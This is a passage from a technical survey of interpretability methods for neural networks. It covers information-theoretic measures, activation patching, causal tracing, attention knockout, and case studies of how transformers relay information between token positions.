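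Each calculation can also be slow. Venkatesh and colleagues needed more than 11 hours to train and analyze the synthetic networks, although these had only three hidden neurons. For the numerals, they used a quicker estimate based on correlations, which reduced the flow and pruning calculations to less than two minutes. This estimate treats all variables as Gaussian, and it gave erratic results on the synthetic data, which contained nonlinear relationships. It would also give exactly zero for the encrypted layer, because M, Z and M XOR Z are pairwise uncorrelated. The numeral experiment therefore could not have detected this kind of joint code, which was the reason for conditioning on subsets.

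Intersection information needs the fewest samples to estimate when it is measured for one neuron. With ten labels, ten possible answers and a neuron reduced to two values, there are only 200 combinations. Each additional neuron doubles that number. For recordings of realistic size, Lorenz and colleagues recommend direct counting for at most two or three neurons. For larger groups, they first condense the activity into fewer variables, for example with a classifier. They warn that the error from too few samples can be as large as the true information.

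This error affects some kinds of information more than others. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, simulated neurons with known synergy and redundancy and found that small samples inflate synergy far more than redundancy. The gap widens as the number of possible responses increases. Intersection information consists of redundancy, so it should be less biased. The conditional information behind M-information flow should be more biased if researchers estimate it by counting, because it includes synergy. Taking the maximum over many sets increases the bias, because the highest estimate is often one that is too high by chance.

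The problem remains even when we test only whether a flow exists. In the reward network, each connection must be tested with every possible set S of the 16 other connections, which makes 65,536 tests. If a connection carries nothing and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 3,300 tests will indicate a flow by chance, and one is enough to count the connection as a carrier. A stricter threshold prevents this but makes the tests more likely to miss weak flows.

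## Replacing or blocking activations to test what is used

Interventions can distinguish a relay from an unused copy of it, which M-information flow and intersection information cannot. In transformers, researchers usually intervene by copying activations from one run into another or by blocking attention from some token positions to others.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts with different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". The method takes three runs:

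1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the altered run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component with its stored value from the clean run. The model then recalculates everything that depends on this component.

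The output measure is often a difference between logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. If D is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the recovered share is

(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_clean − D_altered).

Suppose D is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the altered run and 1.9 in the patched run. The recovered share is (1.9 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.7, so patching this one activation restores 70 percent of the difference. A component that has no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean value of D scores 1.

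In this test, the message is whatever differs between the two prompts, here the landmark. A neuron with the same activation in both runs scores zero, because copying its activation changes nothing. Patching therefore avoids the damage that neuron knockout can do by removing a constant activation. A copy of a relay also scores zero if nothing downstream responds to it.

### Sufficient and necessary activations

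Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the altered run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this tests whether the clean activation was necessary to keep the answer, while copying a clean activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

The small network with two duplicate neurons, A and B, shows the difference. Each adds 1 to the output neuron's input for low numerals and 0 for high ones. The clean image shows a 2 and the altered image an 8. The results for neuron A depend on the threshold that the output neuron's input must exceed to report "low":

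| Threshold | A's clean activation in the altered run | A's altered activation in the clean run | Neuron A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | input 1, "low" | input 1, "low" | sufficient, not necessary |
| 1.5 | input 1, "high" | input 1, "high" | necessary, not sufficient |

Only the test of sufficiency detects a relay that has a duplicate, and only the test of necessity detects one that needs a partner, so a negative result on one test does not show that the neuron is unused.

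### The choice of prompt and measure

Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the original prompt's key tokens instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They restored the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower". The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced the subject instead. Across different numbers of adjacent layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

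The researchers suspect that noise has effects beyond removing information, because the model never saw such inputs in training. Their evidence comes from a task in which John and Mary go somewhere, John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary. GPT-2 small has attention heads that copy the right name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads give 58 percent of their attention to Mary's position. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads gave 26 percent to Mary and 21 percent to John. Restoring the heads that normally direct them recovered only 49 percent of the logit difference. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary" instead of adding noise, restoring the same heads recovered all of it.

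Which heads the method finds also depends on which tokens are altered. Altering the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main name-copying heads, while altering the names at their other positions revealed all three with almost every variant of the method. This makes sense if the method traces the information that the altered tokens carry, since the second "John" indicates which name to exclude and the earlier names supply the words to copy.

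Replacing activations can also push them outside their normal range when the prompts are ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three more elaborate replacement methods, including one that only shifts activations along an average direction. All three produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural ones are from each other, even where the model's behaviour looked right. In such cases, the model may reach the expected answer through a pathway it would not normally use.

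Probability is a less reliable output measure than the logit difference. Suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers and that D, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", starts at −3. A component that adds 2 to D raises the probability of "Paris" from 5 to 27 percent. If a second component adds another 2, the probability rises from 27 to 73 percent, so the second appears about twice as important although both changed D equally.

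Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In the altered run of the John-and-Mary task, the average probability of the correct name was only 3 percent, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the two heads known to oppose the answer when they measured probability. They found both with the logit difference, which has no such floor. The logit difference also cancels the effect of any head that favours all names equally.

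### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known early use of patching in language models is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the subject's tokens and then restored one hidden state at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss.

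States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from them. Meng and colleagues' discovery was the earlier site, at the subject's last token. When they restored only the feed-forward outputs there, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

They then restored hidden states at this token while holding its feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not cause this change. The lower states therefore seem to act through the feed-forward networks in the middle layers.

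The contrast between feed-forward networks and attention is less certain than it looks, because the single-component tests restored several adjacent layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each feed-forward network separately and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of restoring the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects. Restoring a window blocks altered information that would otherwise re-enter between the restored layers, and several layers may also complete a calculation that none can complete alone.

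The result also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward networks at the subject's last token. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the original pattern in four models that fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. In those models, feed-forward networks contributed most at the early site and attention contributed most at the late one.

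Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing facts that a model had learned. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen subject. In one test, the edited model gave the new answer in 99.8 percent of cases, although ordinary retraining of a single layer achieved 99.6 percent.

Successfully editing a fact at a layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing predicts which edits work. Once the analysis accounted for the choice of layer, a fact's tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variance in editing success. One plausible reason is that later layers take the running total in the residual stream as input, so an edit can add a new answer at many layers, regardless of which layer supplied the old one.

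### Tracing many components at once

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended causal tracing to sets of components, because components can duplicate each other or work only together. They found pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small whose joint effect was larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

As with relay information, the difficulty is the number of sets. There are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to choose a tenth of the 384 attention heads in GPT-2 medium. Yan and colleagues therefore let each component be partly replaced. Component i has a dial mᵢ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

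(1 − mᵢ) × (its normal output) + mᵢ × (its output on the altered prompt).

Because the dials are continuous, gradient descent can adjust them all together. It searches for settings that have a large effect on the model's behaviour, while one penalty discourages high values and another discourages values between 0 and 1. Both penalties grow during the search. The search stops when few enough dials are above 0.5, and the components with those dials form the chosen set.

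One experiment measured gender bias. A prompt such as "The technician told the customer that she" can continue in a way that makes "she" the customer or the technician. The altered prompt has "he" in place of "she". The score is the proportional change in the ratio between the probabilities of the anti-stereotypical and stereotypical continuations, so 0.2 means that the ratio rose by 20 percent. The results for GPT-2 medium were:

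| Method | Score with 10 percent of heads | Score with 40 percent of heads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 minutes |
| heads with the strongest separate effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 minutes |
| greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 minutes |
| gradient search | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 minutes |

The gradient search came close to the greedy search and was 229 times as fast. Choosing heads by their separate effects worked especially badly in Llama 3.2 1B. The score fell from 0.450 with 10 percent of the heads to 0.366 with 40 percent, so adding individually strong heads made the set weaker. In the same model, the gradient search's score rose from 0.477 with 30 percent of the heads to 2.449 with 40 percent. The score is a ratio, which can jump like this when its denominator becomes small, so scores are hard to compare between models.

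When Yan and colleagues searched over attention heads and individual feed-forward neurons together, they got almost only neurons, which were far more numerous and had a stronger combined effect. They solved this by treating each layer's neurons as one component. In the 40-layer LLaMA 13B, a set of ten components then contained eight heads and two feed-forward networks. The method doesn't guarantee the best set, and its penalties need tuning for each task.

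### Backup components and counterweights

Removing an important head from a transformer may do less damage than expected, because other components partly compensate. *HydraHead* (2026) warns that removing heads one at a time therefore underestimates the importance of heads that have backups. The backups are even harder to find, since removing one has little effect while the main head is working.

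*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) avoids this problem by removing the main heads first and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters. It tested this method on the John-and-Mary task, for which earlier work had identified eight of GPT-2 small's 141 remaining heads as backups. A good method should rank these eight above the rest. Given a randomly chosen backup and a randomly chosen non-backup, removing heads one at a time ranks the backup higher about 60 percent of the time, little better than chance. Removing the main heads first raises this to 94 percent.

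But *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a loss can be smaller than expected because another component was already opposing the removed one, not because it took over the removed one's work. Suppose that one head adds 5 to the correct answer's logit, and a second head, acting as a counterweight, always subtracts 40 percent of what the first adds. Together they contribute 3. Removing the first head also removes the second head's subtraction of 2, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. In the John-and-Mary task, all seven heads that followed the pattern predicted for such a coupling were counterweights.

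### Blocking attention between positions

Patching locates states that can restore an answer. Attention knockout tests where information has to travel by blocking attention between chosen positions and observing how the prediction changes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method.

To stop position r from attending to position c, researchers set the score between r's query and c's key to minus infinity in every head of a layer. Softmax then gives c an attention weight of zero. The other weights increase because they must add up to one, which can slightly disturb the output even when c held nothing useful. The usual control is to block the same number of unrelated positions.

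Geva and colleagues applied each block to 9 adjacent layers of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, and to 5 of the 28 in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly. Blocking the last position's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its access to the rest of the prompt reduced the probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

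### Information that has already leaked

A knockout can miss a source completely. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies the subject from position 2 to position 5, and a head in layer 8 copies it from position 5 to the last position. Blocking the last position from reading position 2 in every layer has no effect, even though all the subject information came from position 2. Blocking position 5 from reading position 2 also has no effect if the blocked window starts at layer 4, because layer 3 has already made the copy.

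In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) blocked the answer position from reading the question in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. When the question came after the image, accuracy on 250 yes-or-no pairs fell by only 5.6 percentage points, from 58.8 percent. They point out that the tokens between the question and the answer had already read the question and could still pass on its content.

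With the question before the image, the same knockout changed accuracy by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The answer may still have depended on the question, because hundreds of image positions had already attended to it. Blocking the answer from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and blocking everything after the question lowered it by 20.4. Blocking random text of the same length made almost no difference in either order.

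### Patching and knockout in the same model

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used both methods to follow one message through Laya, a model that chooses between options in a single pass. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model reads the option's score. When they moved each name to another option's description, a version of Laya they had trained further followed the misplaced name in 66.9 percent of 320 test questions.

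Blocking the connections from each option's name to its marker in layers 14 to 17 of 28 lowered this to 16.2 percent, and blocking them in every layer lowered it to at most 5.6 percent on either half of the questions. Little information about the name therefore reached the markers through other tokens. Blocking layers 14 to 17 barely changed accuracy with the original names, from 90.3 to 90.0 percent, because the descriptions were enough to answer the questions.

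For patching, the clean run had the original names and the altered run had the misplaced ones. Khan and colleagues restored either the markers or the name tokens after a given layer and calculated the recovered share of the correct option's lead. On half of the questions, the shares were:

| Restored tokens | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
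| markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Up to layer 12, restoring the correct activations at the names fixes almost all of the error. Restoring them at the markers fixes almost none of it, because later layers still copy information from the wrong names to the markers. By layer 20 that information has already been copied, so restoring the names is too late to help. The information therefore moves from the names to the markers mostly between layers 13 and 19, which agrees with the knockout results.

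No single head was responsible for name-following. Replacing one head's output with its average reduced name-following by at most 8.8 percentage points, while blocking the name connections in layer 16 alone reduced it by 41.2 points. A head's attention to the name was a poor predictor of the effect of removing that head, with a correlation of 0.01.

### Effective information

Patching and knockout depend on particular prompts. Effective information measures what the connections between two layers can transmit, whatever the data. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, give each neuron in a layer L₁ random activations, independent of the others and spread evenly over its range. They then record the next layer, L₂, and calculate

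EI = I(L₁; L₂) with L₁ set at random.

Because the experimenter chose the activations in L₁ at random, any dependence between the layers must come from the connections. Ordinary mutual information between layers may also reflect a common cause in the images.

Marrow and colleagues also calculate sensitivity, which is the sum of the information that each connection transmits when all other neurons in L₁ are set to zero. Sensitivity minus effective information is called degeneracy, and is meant to show how much information is lost where connections overlap. With two neurons A and B that can be only 0 or 1, three simple cases are:

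| Next layer | Effective information | Sensitivity | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| one copy of A, one copy of B | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| two copies of A | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| one neuron, active only if A and B are both 1 | 0.81 bits | 0 | −0.81 bits |

In the last case, neither connection transmits anything when the other neuron is zero, so sensitivity does not capture their joint effect. Degeneracy then becomes negative, so it does not always represent a loss.

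A connection with a large weight does not necessarily transmit much information. For a single connection to a sigmoid neuron, whose output lies between 0 and 1, effective information is highest at a weight of about 2.72. With much larger weights, the output is close to 1 for almost every input. This is a reason to be cautious about scoring connections by weight size, as the pruning experiments with M-information flow did.

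In networks trained on flower measurements and handwritten digits, effective information changed most while the error was falling fastest. When Marrow and colleagues added hidden layers that the digit task did not need, their sensitivity and degeneracy hardly changed during training. The networks were tiny. Calculating effective information accurately took ten million random samples for layers of up to six neurons, so the researchers shrank the images to 25 pixels and used only five digits. The values also depend on the number of bins used for each activation.

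Effective information measures a layer's capacity, and a trained network may use little of it. The measure is computed from random combinations of activations, most of which real images never produce, and a neuron that is constant on every image counts as much as one that varies. It also does not track any particular property of the input, so it cannot show whether the transmitted bits concern the class or the thickness of the strokes.

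### Finished answers and intermediate values

An intervention can show that a network uses a channel without showing what the channel carries. Suppose one module has information about who holds each object and another has information about where each person is. When the network is asked where the football is, the first module might send the holder's name, which the second uses to look up the place. Or the first module might work out the place by itself and send that. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) calls the first case recombination and the second relay. "Relay" here means forwarding a finished answer, which is narrower than the usual sense of a part that carries information.

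Cutting the channel ruins the answer in both cases. An ordinary patch may not help either. If the second input differs only in who holds the football, forwarding its answer and looking up its holder lead to the same place. He and Wu therefore choose inputs for which the possibilities give three different answers:

| | Holder of the football | Jeff's location | Bill's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| original input | Jeff | room | hospital |
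| second input | Bill | not needed | kitchen |

The experiment runs the network on the original input but replaces the first module's message with the one it produced on the second input. If the receiving module doesn't use the message, the answer is "room". If the module forwards a finished answer from the message, the answer is "kitchen". If the message contains the name Bill and the module uses it to retrieve Bill's entry from its own records, the answer is "hospital".

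To check this test, He and Wu built networks whose architecture determines what the message must contain. In the relay design, the receiver first sends the first module an encoded table of locations, which allows that module to compute the answer. The receiver's output stage then receives only a message of 32 numbers, so the first module has to send the answer in it. In the recombination design, the first module sends information about the person, and the receiver combines it with its own records.

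He and Wu trained two relay networks and two recombination networks and tested each on 1,024 cases. Without intervention, all four answered every case correctly. With the channel off, the relay networks answered 27 and 62 cases correctly, and the recombination networks 269 and 262. After the transplant, in all 1,024 cases, both relay networks gave the second input's answer and both recombination networks gave the combined answer.

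Training alone can produce the same difference. He and Wu trained two networks with identical architecture, in which the first module could read all the records. In training one network, they scrambled the receiver's location records so only the first module could work out the answer. An ordinary patch moved both networks to the second input's answer in all 512 cases. The three-value transplant gave the forwarded answer 512 times in the network trained with scrambled records and the combined answer 512 times in the other.

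In He and Wu's four main networks, where each module could read only its own records, the transplant produced the combined answer in 97.2 percent of 2,048 cases. They then tested whether the message acts by changing what the receiver looks up. When they kept the transplanted message but restored the receiver's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 cases. Installing only the changed queries, with the original message in place, reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. The change in queries was therefore both necessary and sufficient for the transplant's effect.

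The transplant can also detect a channel that has a backup. He and Wu added a second route to two networks and trained them with the main channel set to zero in half of the examples. Setting the channel to zero after training reduced the number of correct answers out of 512 by only 22 in one network and 6 in the other, so it looked almost unused. Replacing its content with that of another input lowered the number by 96 and 84. The three-value transplant changed 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

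They also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. The model first names an owner and then looks up that person's locker code in a table. Transplanting the activation at the name token raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Replacing that token's keys and values with averages in every layer still left 69 correct answers, down from 100, so the model had other routes to the owner's name.

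## How transformers pass information between token positions

In a transformer, only attention moves information from one token position to another, and each move takes at least one layer. Information can move directly, when the position that uses it attends to the source, or in stages through intermediate tokens.

One position can read directly from another in a single layer, but only if the source already holds the information in a usable form, which it often does not. In a program that sets K to "apple", B to K and D to B, the line that sets D does not contain "apple". The model has to connect the lines at some position before it can print the value of D.

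### Direct and indirect routes

Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the set of all indirect routes between two tokens their runway. They derive a limit on how strongly the vector at a later position d can depend on the vector at an earlier position s. Let Aₜ be the matrix of attention weights in layer t, where row d and column s hold the weight that d gives to s. Let I be the identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream carrying each vector forward unchanged. After r layers, the dependence is at most

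Cʳ × [(I + Aᵣ) … (I + A₂)(I + A₁)] in row d, column s,

where C is a constant. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route from s to d.

For example, take three tokens and two layers with the same attention weights. Token 2 attends equally to itself and token 1. Token 3's weights are 0.1 on token 1, 0.6 on token 2 and 0.3 on itself. The entry for token 3 and token 1 is then 0.63, of which 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 comes through token 2, so almost half of token 1's possible influence on token 3 is indirect.

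The formula gives an upper limit on how much information could flow by each route, and the actual flow may be lower. It also explains why indirect flow is hard to prevent. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so every token in between picks up at least a little of what came before. Token 3 can attend less to token 2, but it cannot filter out the part of token 2's vector that came from token 1.

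An early example of such a relay came from in-context learning, where a prompt contains a few solved examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Label Words are Anchors* that the label words collect information about their examples in the early layers, and the last position reads it from them in later layers. Stopping the label words from attending to the text before them disturbed the predictions if done in the first few layers, but made little difference in the last few.

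### A relay from question to answer in Qwen3-VL-8B

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traced one relay from end to end in the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B. Each image was a strip of four panels, each containing a different shape with a letter inside it. A typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model had to produce the letter at the colon. It was right 98.9 percent of the time.

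To answer, the model has to find the panel with the star and then read the letter there. Gandikota and colleagues call the location of the panel a pointer. They copied activations from a source run into a target run, using pairs in which each possible message would lead to a different answer. A pair might look like this:

| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
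| target | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | star |
| source | square, W | circle, X | heart, Y | star, Z | heart |

Without a patch, the target's answer is A. If the copied activation carries the request for a heart, the answer becomes B, the letter in the target's own heart. If it carries the pointer to panel 3, the answer becomes C. If it carries the source's arrangement of shapes, in which the star is in panel 4, the answer becomes D. If it carries the finished answer, the answer becomes Y, the source's letter. Like He and Wu's transplants between modules, this design shows what a message contains as well as its effect.

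The researchers first replaced the whole residual-stream vector at the colon, one layer at a time. (All the studies in this section number layers from zero.) Up to layer 20, the target kept its own answer in at least 99.6 percent of cases. From layer 23 to layer 29, it mostly followed the source's pointer, with a peak of 78.6 percent at layer 24, so the colon holds a location at these layers. From layer 30, it repeated the source's letter in at least 95 percent of cases, so the colon holds a letter by then.

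The pointer also appeared earlier in the prompt, at the word for the shape. Copying the vector at that word transferred the request at layers up to 15, and around layer 20 it transferred the pointer in 36.1 percent of cases. Copying the vector at any single token between the shape word and the colon did not change the answer.

### Binding, relay and gaze heads

To find the heads responsible, Gandikota and colleagues tested all 1,152 attention heads one at a time on 200 pairs and ranked them by effect. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many top heads to keep and 500 more to measure the results. For comparison, they applied each patch to the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

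Sixteen "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21 compute the pointer at the shape word. Their queries carry the request, and the keys of the image tokens carry the arrangement of shapes. Copying the source's queries into the eight strongest query heads gave the answer for the request (B in the example) in 81.0 percent of cases. Copying the source's image keys into the eight strongest key heads gave the answer for the arrangement (D) in 83.1 percent. Doing both moved the pointer itself (C) in 95.0 percent. Giving the binding heads the source's image values instead left the answer unchanged in 95.4 percent of cases, so these heads write a location rather than the letter there.

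Sixteen "relay heads" then bring the pointer to the colon. Eleven of them are in layers 19 to 23, and the other five are in later layers. Finally, 32 "gaze heads" in layers 19 to 34 use the pointer in their queries to find the panel and fetch the letter. The main tests were:

| Intervention | Outcome | Chosen heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy the binding heads' outputs at the shape word | answer from the source's panel | 85.9% | at most 0.1% |
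| copy the values that the relay heads read at the colon | answer from the source's panel | 87.5% | at most 0.1% |
| block the relay heads' attention from the colon to the text | original answer kept | 7.8% | 99.8% |
| copy the gaze heads' queries at the colon | answer from the source's panel | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| hide the image from everything except the shape word and the gaze heads | original answer kept | 95.1% | 4.8% |

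The source's prompt also differs from the target's in other ways, so the second row does not show that the relay heads carry the pointer that the binding heads made. Gandikota and colleagues therefore ran the target with only the binding heads' outputs changed, then copied the relay heads' values from this run into an otherwise untouched run of the target. The answer moved to the source's panel in 89.0 percent of cases. When they kept the change in the binding heads but restored the relay heads' original values, the original answer returned in 99.8 percent of cases. The relay heads are therefore sufficient to carry this pointer, and the pointer has almost no effect without them.

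The blocking test in the third row is harder to interpret because the block cut the relay heads off from all the text, including the rest of the question. Guessing among the four letters would give 25 percent, so the score of 7.8 percent suggests that the block did more than hide the pointer.

Blocking attention more selectively shows which routes the pointer takes. Seven tokens stand between the shape word and the colon, which allows 127 different indirect routes. When the colon could not attend to the shape word, the model kept 99.7 percent of its answers. When only the tokens in between could not attend to it, the model kept 90.6 percent. When neither the colon nor those tokens could attend to it, the model kept 25.3 percent, the same as guessing. The pointer therefore travels both directly and indirectly, and the indirect routes can almost fully replace the direct one.

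Information about the letter also has a backup path. With the gaze heads blocked from the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2 percent of cases, because the tokens in between had also received information about the letter. Blocking those tokens too reduced accuracy to 2.6 percent. The gaze heads are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

The heads are named for what they do at particular positions, and one head can have several names. Four of the 16 relay heads and four of the 16 binding heads are also gaze heads.

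### Why the model rebuilds its place in a list

When a question has several answers, such as which letters are inside hearts in a strip of six panels, the model has to track its progress through them. Gandikota and colleagues found that it recomputes its progress from the letters it has already written. It cannot simply pass a running record from each answer to the next, because every transfer would use up at least one layer.

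The researchers tested three forms that this record might take by copying the vector from the source run's last comma to the target run's colon. The source had written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The target had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and had written nothing. If the vector recorded the number of finished answers, the target would go to its third heart, in panel 3. If it recorded which panels were finished, the target would go to panel 1, the first heart outside that set. If it recorded only the last finished position, the target would go to panel 6, the first heart after panel 4.

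The copied vector behaved like a count in 77.8 to 90.8 percent of cases in layers 13 to 18, and like a position in 98.4 percent of cases at layer 20. The information comes from the last letter written, where largely the same binding heads match that letter to its panel. When the comma could not attend to that letter, the model repeated the letter in 67.8 percent of cases.

### Larger models, other families and other questions

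Gandikota and colleagues repeated the search for relay heads in three other sizes of Qwen3-VL. The heads they found could carry the pointer in every size, but the models did not depend on them equally:

| Result | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relay values move the answer to the source's panel | 84.5% | 95.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| original answer kept with the relay heads blocked from the text | 3.0% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 100% |
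| original answer kept when no later token can attend to the shape word | 10.5% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 31.0% |

In the 32B model, blocking the 16 relay heads changed nothing, although the answer still depended on the shape word. Other heads evidently carry the pointer too. A search for the smallest set of heads that can move a message may therefore miss much of the relay in a large model.

The researchers also tested five models from other families but did not search for individual heads. All five lost 69 to 80 percent of their answers when later tokens could not attend to the shape word. In LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3 and Pixtral, copying the vector at the colon moved the pointer in 65.5 to 84.0 percent of cases. In Gemma 3 and Idefics3 it did so in only 30.5 and 38.5 percent, not far above chance. These two models may spread the pointer over several tokens.

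The route depends on the wording of the question even within the 8B model. With the original question, the relay heads could move the answer in 47.3 percent of cases by reading the shape word alone. When the question continued for two sentences after the shape word, reading that word alone never moved the answer, but reading the later tokens could move it in 67.0 percent of cases. The same heads take part in both cases, but they get the pointer from different positions.

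### Chains of variable assignments

The panel task requires only one handover of the message. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, studied programs that require many. One line sets a variable to a noun, such as K = apple, and each later line copies a variable set in an earlier line, called its parent line. Each program contains several such chains, and the model has to print the value of one variable.

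Thirteen ordinary pretrained models followed these chains for only 1.4 to 3.6 lines before their accuracy at choosing among three possible nouns fell below 80 percent. Extra layers did not help much. OLMo-3 7B, with 32 layers, and OLMo-3 32B, with 64, both reached about 2.6 lines.

Jin and colleagues used linear probes to test whether each line's activations showed which chain the line belonged to. They counted a chain as readable up to a given line if the probes were at least 75 percent accurate on that line and every earlier one. In Qwen3-8B, the readable part reached the fourth line at layer 17 and extended no further in the rest of the model's 36 layers. The final query could follow one or two more links by itself. A late layer then copied the resulting noun to the output, whether or not it was correct.

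They then trained a small edit for layer 14 and left every original weight unchanged. It replaces the vector h that enters the layer at each position with

s × h + BAh,

where s is a single number, A reduces the 4,096 entries of h to eight, and B expands them to 4,096 again. This adds 65,537 trained numbers, less than 0.01 percent of the model. On programs with two chains of 24 lines, the share of correct answers rose from 15.5 to 99 percent.

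Part of this gain comes from printing either of the two nouns, rather than from choosing the correct one. The unedited model scored below the 50 percent expected from choosing between the nouns at random, so it must often have printed something else. An edit trained for layer 26 scored 54.5 percent, so it taught the model to print one of the nouns but not which one. In the same comparison, the edit at layer 14 scored 96.5 percent. The 42-point difference is a better estimate of what the longer relay contributes.

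With the edit at layer 14, the readable part of a 16-line chain grew quickly over seven layers, as heads attended to lines further up the same chain:

| Layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last readable line | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| number of lines up that attention reaches | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The readable part did not grow in any layer by more lines than attention could reach. The model can cover 16 lines in so few layers because a line can receive information about its chain from a line several lines above it, even if its parent has not yet received that information.

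### Cutting the chain

A readable line might still have no effect on the answer. Jin and colleagues therefore blocked attention from each line to its parent and measured how often the edited Qwen3-8B chose the right noun out of two:

| Blocked attention | 6 lines | 8 lines | 12 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the parent line, layers 14 to 22 | 53% | 48% | 55% |
| to the matching line of the other chain | 99% | 93% | 90% |
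| to the parent line, layers 23 to 29 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Without access to the parent line in layers 14 to 22, the model did no better than chance. Blocking that access in layers 23 to 29 did almost no harm, because by then every line had received the information. The control in the middle row shows that removing a comparable amount of attention does not explain the result.

Removing heads gave a similar result. On 16-line programs with the two chains mixed, removing ten heads that attend to parent lines lowered accuracy from 89 to 53 percent, while removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 83 percent.

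The edit acts on each token position separately, so the unchanged attention heads must carry information between positions. Training the edit for the program lines alone preserved the gain, while training it for the query alone added only two to four lines. The edit also has to come early enough. Moving it from layer 20 to layer 21 reduced the length of the chains Qwen3-8B could follow from 20.5 lines to 5.2.

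If the number of layers limits the relay, running the same layers again should extend it. When Jin and colleagues trained an edited Qwen3-8B to repeat layers 14 to 22, its accuracy on 64-line programs rose from 34 percent with a single pass to 66 percent with one repetition and 92 percent with two.

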